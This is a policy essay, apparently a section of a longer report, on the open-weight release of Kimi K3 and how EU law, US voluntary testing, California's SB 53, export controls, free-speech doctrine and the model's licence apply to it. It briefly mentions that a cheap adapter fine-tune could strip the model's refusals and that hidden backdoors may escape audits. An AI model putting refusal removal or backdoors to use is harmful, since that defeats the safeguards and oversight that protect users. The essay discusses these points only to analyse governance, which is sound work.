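A fuller assessment wouldn't have fitted between K3's launch and the release of its weights. If CAISI had received the weights on launch day and needed the same 22 days as for GLM-5.2, it would have published on 7 August, 11 days after the release. NTIA, a US government agency, cites an estimate that substantial research during a staged release takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights, partly out of concern about spam and offensive output, and RedMonk (2026) notes that it published them nine months later. At launch, Moonshot had also set a deadline for releasing K3's weights, and there was no sign that outside results could change it.

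A longer first stage could have been useful without being public. A few vetted teams with early weights could measure how much a model can help an attacker in the worst case, while the developer can still hold it back. But only publication provides a reference copy that any customer can use to check a host, and tests by people whom no developer would have invited.

Those two gains probably justify publishing a model that adds little to what attackers can already download, but they don't justify publishing one that would give attackers a major new ability. K3 is hard to classify because it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models, and the institutes hadn't finished testing it when Moonshot published the weights.

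### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

K3's launch also set off a public argument among American companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model's near-frontier performance at a low price prompted a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

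Much of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Nvidia and dated 24 July, is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who don't depend on one supplier. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company. It adds that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

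Amodei replied within days in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

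He rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccination programme takes years. The letter's examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and patch it. Both arguments could be right about their own examples, in which case a model strong in both fields would help attackers more in biology and defenders more in cybersecurity.

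The letter has the weaker position on timing. The protections it proposes would be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a hosted service, whose operator can respond once a harm appears. But published weights cannot be withdrawn, even if people later demonstrate a harm by using the model.

Amodei's proposal has practical problems. It relies on tests that few developers of open models have reported. He also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires the Chinese government to take part. He thinks Chinese participation may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

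Both sides stand to profit from their positions. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models widen demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large developers. The signatories also include Hugging Face, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and hosts such as Together and Fireworks, all of which gain when more people run open models.

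Anthropic sells access to closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, say safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Amodei's proposal partly answers this by pointing to plans that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Rivals with models as strong as Anthropic's would still have to pass the same tests as Anthropic.

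OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells closed models and has also published the weights of gpt-oss. Axios described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally against open models two days before the date on the letter, which OpenAI later signed.

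## What do laws, government policies and licences require?

The mandatory safety tests that Amodei asked for are partly law in the European Union. The American federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements, and its programme for testing models before release reportedly leaves out open weights. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Regime | Who tests | When | Access for outsiders | Do open weights change the duty? |
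|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Before and after release | The European Commission can demand access; developers that signed a voluntary code also admit outside evaluators | Less paperwork for ordinary models, no exemption for the most capable |
| US testing framework (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners | Only the agencies | Reportedly exempt |
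| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies and the auditors they hire | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The auditor checks the company's controls | No exemption reported |
| California's SB 53 | Developers assess their own models | Report due by release | A published report, with no right of access | No |

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and it covers foreign developers who offer a model there. Making the weights available for download counts as offering the model, so Moonshot AI can't avoid the Act by publishing Kimi K3's weights instead of selling access.

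Article 53 requires every developer to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can skip the first two if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and architecture public, but it must still publish the data summary. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks which other AI models generated synthetic training data. Moonshot and Anthropic dispute this point, and outsiders would have no way to check Moonshot's answer.

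The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. Developers of these models have to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They also have to reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption even if it posed no systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if some users need a separate commercial licence, and Moonshot requires large hosting companies to get one.

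### How much training crosses the EU's threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk once the training of a model has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \, N \, D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In an MoE model, the experts that the router doesn't select do none of this work, so $N$ excludes them.

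For K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the threshold is at

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 104 \times 10^9} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 16 trillion tokens. The table gives the same calculation for other models, along with California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach the EU threshold | Tokens to reach California's |
|---|---|---|---|
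| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |

K3 has seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, yet its developer can train it on about four times as much text before reaching the EU's compute threshold. A very large MoE model can therefore stay under the threshold. For example, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

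If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as K2, K3's estimated training compute is $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations, 3% below the threshold. But the estimate omits some of the computation in attention, and the Commission also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. K3 is therefore very likely over the threshold unless Moonshot trained it on less text than K2.

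Anyone can work out $N$ from the downloaded files, but $D$ has to come from the developer. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Outside evaluators and the Commission

The Act doesn't specify how much of the testing outsiders should do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

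Signatories assess the risks before release, using both their own staff and independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

After release, signatories give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' reasoning where it exists. A developer can provide this access by publishing weights. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, much like the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories no longer have to guard the weights against theft once anyone can download them.

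The Code's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. The Code's commitments to outside evaluators therefore didn't cover most of the companies that publish very large models.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may use these powers when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can download K3's weights, so the power to demand access matters more for versions that Moonshot hasn't published.

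A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop Moonshot from offering K3 in the EU, but it wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the EU threshold, that is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Training an adapter for K3 on 10 million tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly half a million times less, and could be enough to remove the model's refusals. The compute used to change a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the change affects safety.

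### Voluntary testing in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It directs officials to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

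Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing models, and it doesn't mention open weights.

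The exemption for open weights would be in the framework that officials then wrote, but the government has confirmed very little about that framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the framework was complete, but it quotes no details from the official. The White House discussed the framework with companies on 4 August. It still hadn't published the text more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

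Public information about how the White House's AI vetting framework treats open-weight models comes from anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said the framework wouldn't apply to these models at all. *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* (NDTV Profit) reports that officials told American companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt, and that the White House had no immediate comment. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports the same exemption for US companies' models.

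The accounts agree, so the exemption probably covers both American and Chinese models. But they may all come from the same few people at one meeting, and outsiders can't check the wording because they don't have the text.

"Exempt" is also an odd word here, because the programme is voluntary. In practice, it matters more whether the developer of an open model can ask for a review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

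Nolan's sources add that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but that officials hadn't clearly defined either term. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of it.

If the reports are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, for which early testing matters most because their developers can't withdraw them after release. Including them might not have changed much for Chinese models, since Moonshot is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but it could have helped with American ones.

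Supporters of a light approach say that rules can't keep up with the technology. According to NDTV Profit, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Nolan also reports a competing proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill in August and would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework.

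The government can test a published model after release whether or not the framework covers it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Outsiders may no longer learn the results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics fear the centre could soften its findings as a result, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

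### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems unexpectedly.
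2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord doesn't prescribe a single testing method. An auditor could therefore find a company's controls satisfactory without repeating any model tests.

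The companies have set deadlines but, as of 3 December, most of the work was still to be done. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

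The accord's signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all published model weights, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. The monitoring it calls for can't cover copies that other people run.

### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

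These large developers have to state how far they involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to hire any, so a company could comply by reporting that nobody independent had tested its model. The law also gives outsiders no right to examine a model.

SB 53 probably doesn't cover K3, because K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the law's compute threshold, ten times as many as for the EU's threshold. Releasing the weights makes no difference to whether the law applies, since its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model.

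### Controls that still work after publication

A government can't recall published weights, but most people who use a model as big as K3 depend on someone else's machines. Those companies can still act:

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face | Remove the files, warn users, publish hashes | Remove copies that people have already downloaded |
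| Hosts | Filter and log requests, ban customers, install a corrected version | Control other hosts or private copies |
| Cloud companies that rent out chips | Check who is renting a large cluster and cut off a customer | See easily which model is running |
| Companies that build products on the model | Choose a version, restrict its permissions, tell customers what they use | Affect anyone else's product |

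None of these controls stops a group that has the model files and its own servers. They work best on ordinary commercial use and on criminals who rent computing power. They would have little effect on a smaller open model that runs on one machine.

According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies that use agents to decide in advance who approves an agent's access, who monitors the agent and who can stop it. It also advises them to give agents temporary credentials with as few permissions as possible. These precautions limit the damage from a hidden backdoor even if no audit has found it.

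The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, so that their customers could act as a further check. The Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed the proposal, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times in November, but it wasn't clear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

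The plan aims to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb replied that it uses few Chinese models, runs them only through approved American providers and keeps the data separate. Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives have opened their own investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

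A notice with only a model's name would be of little use to an auditor. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on a version of Kimi, so test results for the original may not apply to it. For an auditor to trace a product to a tested model, the notice would have to give the hash of the original files, the changes made to them and the name of the host.

### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

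This treats using a hosted model as an export, although no weights leave the company. Whether the law supports that reading is open to argument. On the practical side, the order worked immediately because Anthropic controlled every copy. Anyone auditing Fable that day would also have lost access in the middle of the work. (The model was back by July, when Hugging Face tried to use it.)

Published weights are much harder to restrict because American export rules generally exclude software that anyone can obtain without restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of very large closed models to the list of controlled technology but left out published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

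K3 was also never an American export, since a Chinese company published it. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Two obvious candidates are the chips needed to train K3's successors and the big clusters needed to run K3. But chip controls would not stop a group that already has enough chips.

### Are weights speech?

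A law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The argument for treating model weights as speech relies on an analogy to source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise share weights so that others can study a model and check their findings.

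But K3's parameters differ from source code, which people write and can read. Nobody writes the 2.8 trillion parameters one by one, and a reader can't make sense of them. Most people download K3 to use it, so a court might treat the files more like a machine than a book.

If weights are speech, a rule requiring an agency's approval before publication would be a prior restraint. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and they require safeguards when they do. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and be subject to prompt court review. A rule that required developers to test a model and publish the results, but gave the government no veto over its release, would probably be easier to defend.

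Americans might be able to challenge a ban on downloading K3's weights under the First Amendment, even though Moonshot is in China. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. American researchers could make a similar argument for Chinese weights.

### What the Kimi K3 licence asks

Licence terms can also bind the people who run a model. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3 for free, but sets two conditions for large companies.

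The first concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving others access that lets them control the model's inputs, parameters or training data. If a company in this business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. This does not apply to a service that only passes requests on to other hosts.

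The second condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Willison notes that K2's licence had only this kind of branding rule, so the agreement for hosts is new. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

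Most auditors can ignore both conditions. The licence has no clause against safety tests, removing the model's refusals, or publishing the results, though users have to obey the law. It is less clear whether researchers at a large cloud company can ignore the conditions. Internal use is exempt only if third parties get neither the model nor its outputs, and a published audit often includes transcripts. Whether the company then needs an agreement depends on whether the audit counts as a commercial use. A similar question applies to a shared research facility that lets outsiders run K3 remotely.

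The licence doesn't require hosts to serve the published weights unchanged, disclose quantization or pass Moonshot's own verifier, and Moonshot supplies the model without any warranty. The branding rule makes the name less informative because it also covers products built on altered versions. A company that has heavily retrained K3 may still have to call it Kimi K3.

Nearly every large host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could use these agreements to demand accuracy, for example by requiring hosts to pass the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The licence also exempts customers of "certified inference partners" from both conditions, but it doesn't explain how a partner becomes certified. Without seeing the contracts, an auditor can't assume that an authorised host is accurate. The agreements also give the American government indirect influence over hosting. Officials have talked about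 sanctions over distillation, and sanctions on Moonshot could make it hard for American clouds to sign or keep an agreement.

Hosts can add their own restrictions. Databricks forbids customers from using the Kimi models it hosts, or their outputs, to build or improve a competing model. An auditor who trains a small model to imitate K3, in order to run cheaper tests on it, might break those terms. The K3 licence has no such ban, so the auditor could do the same work with the downloaded weights.
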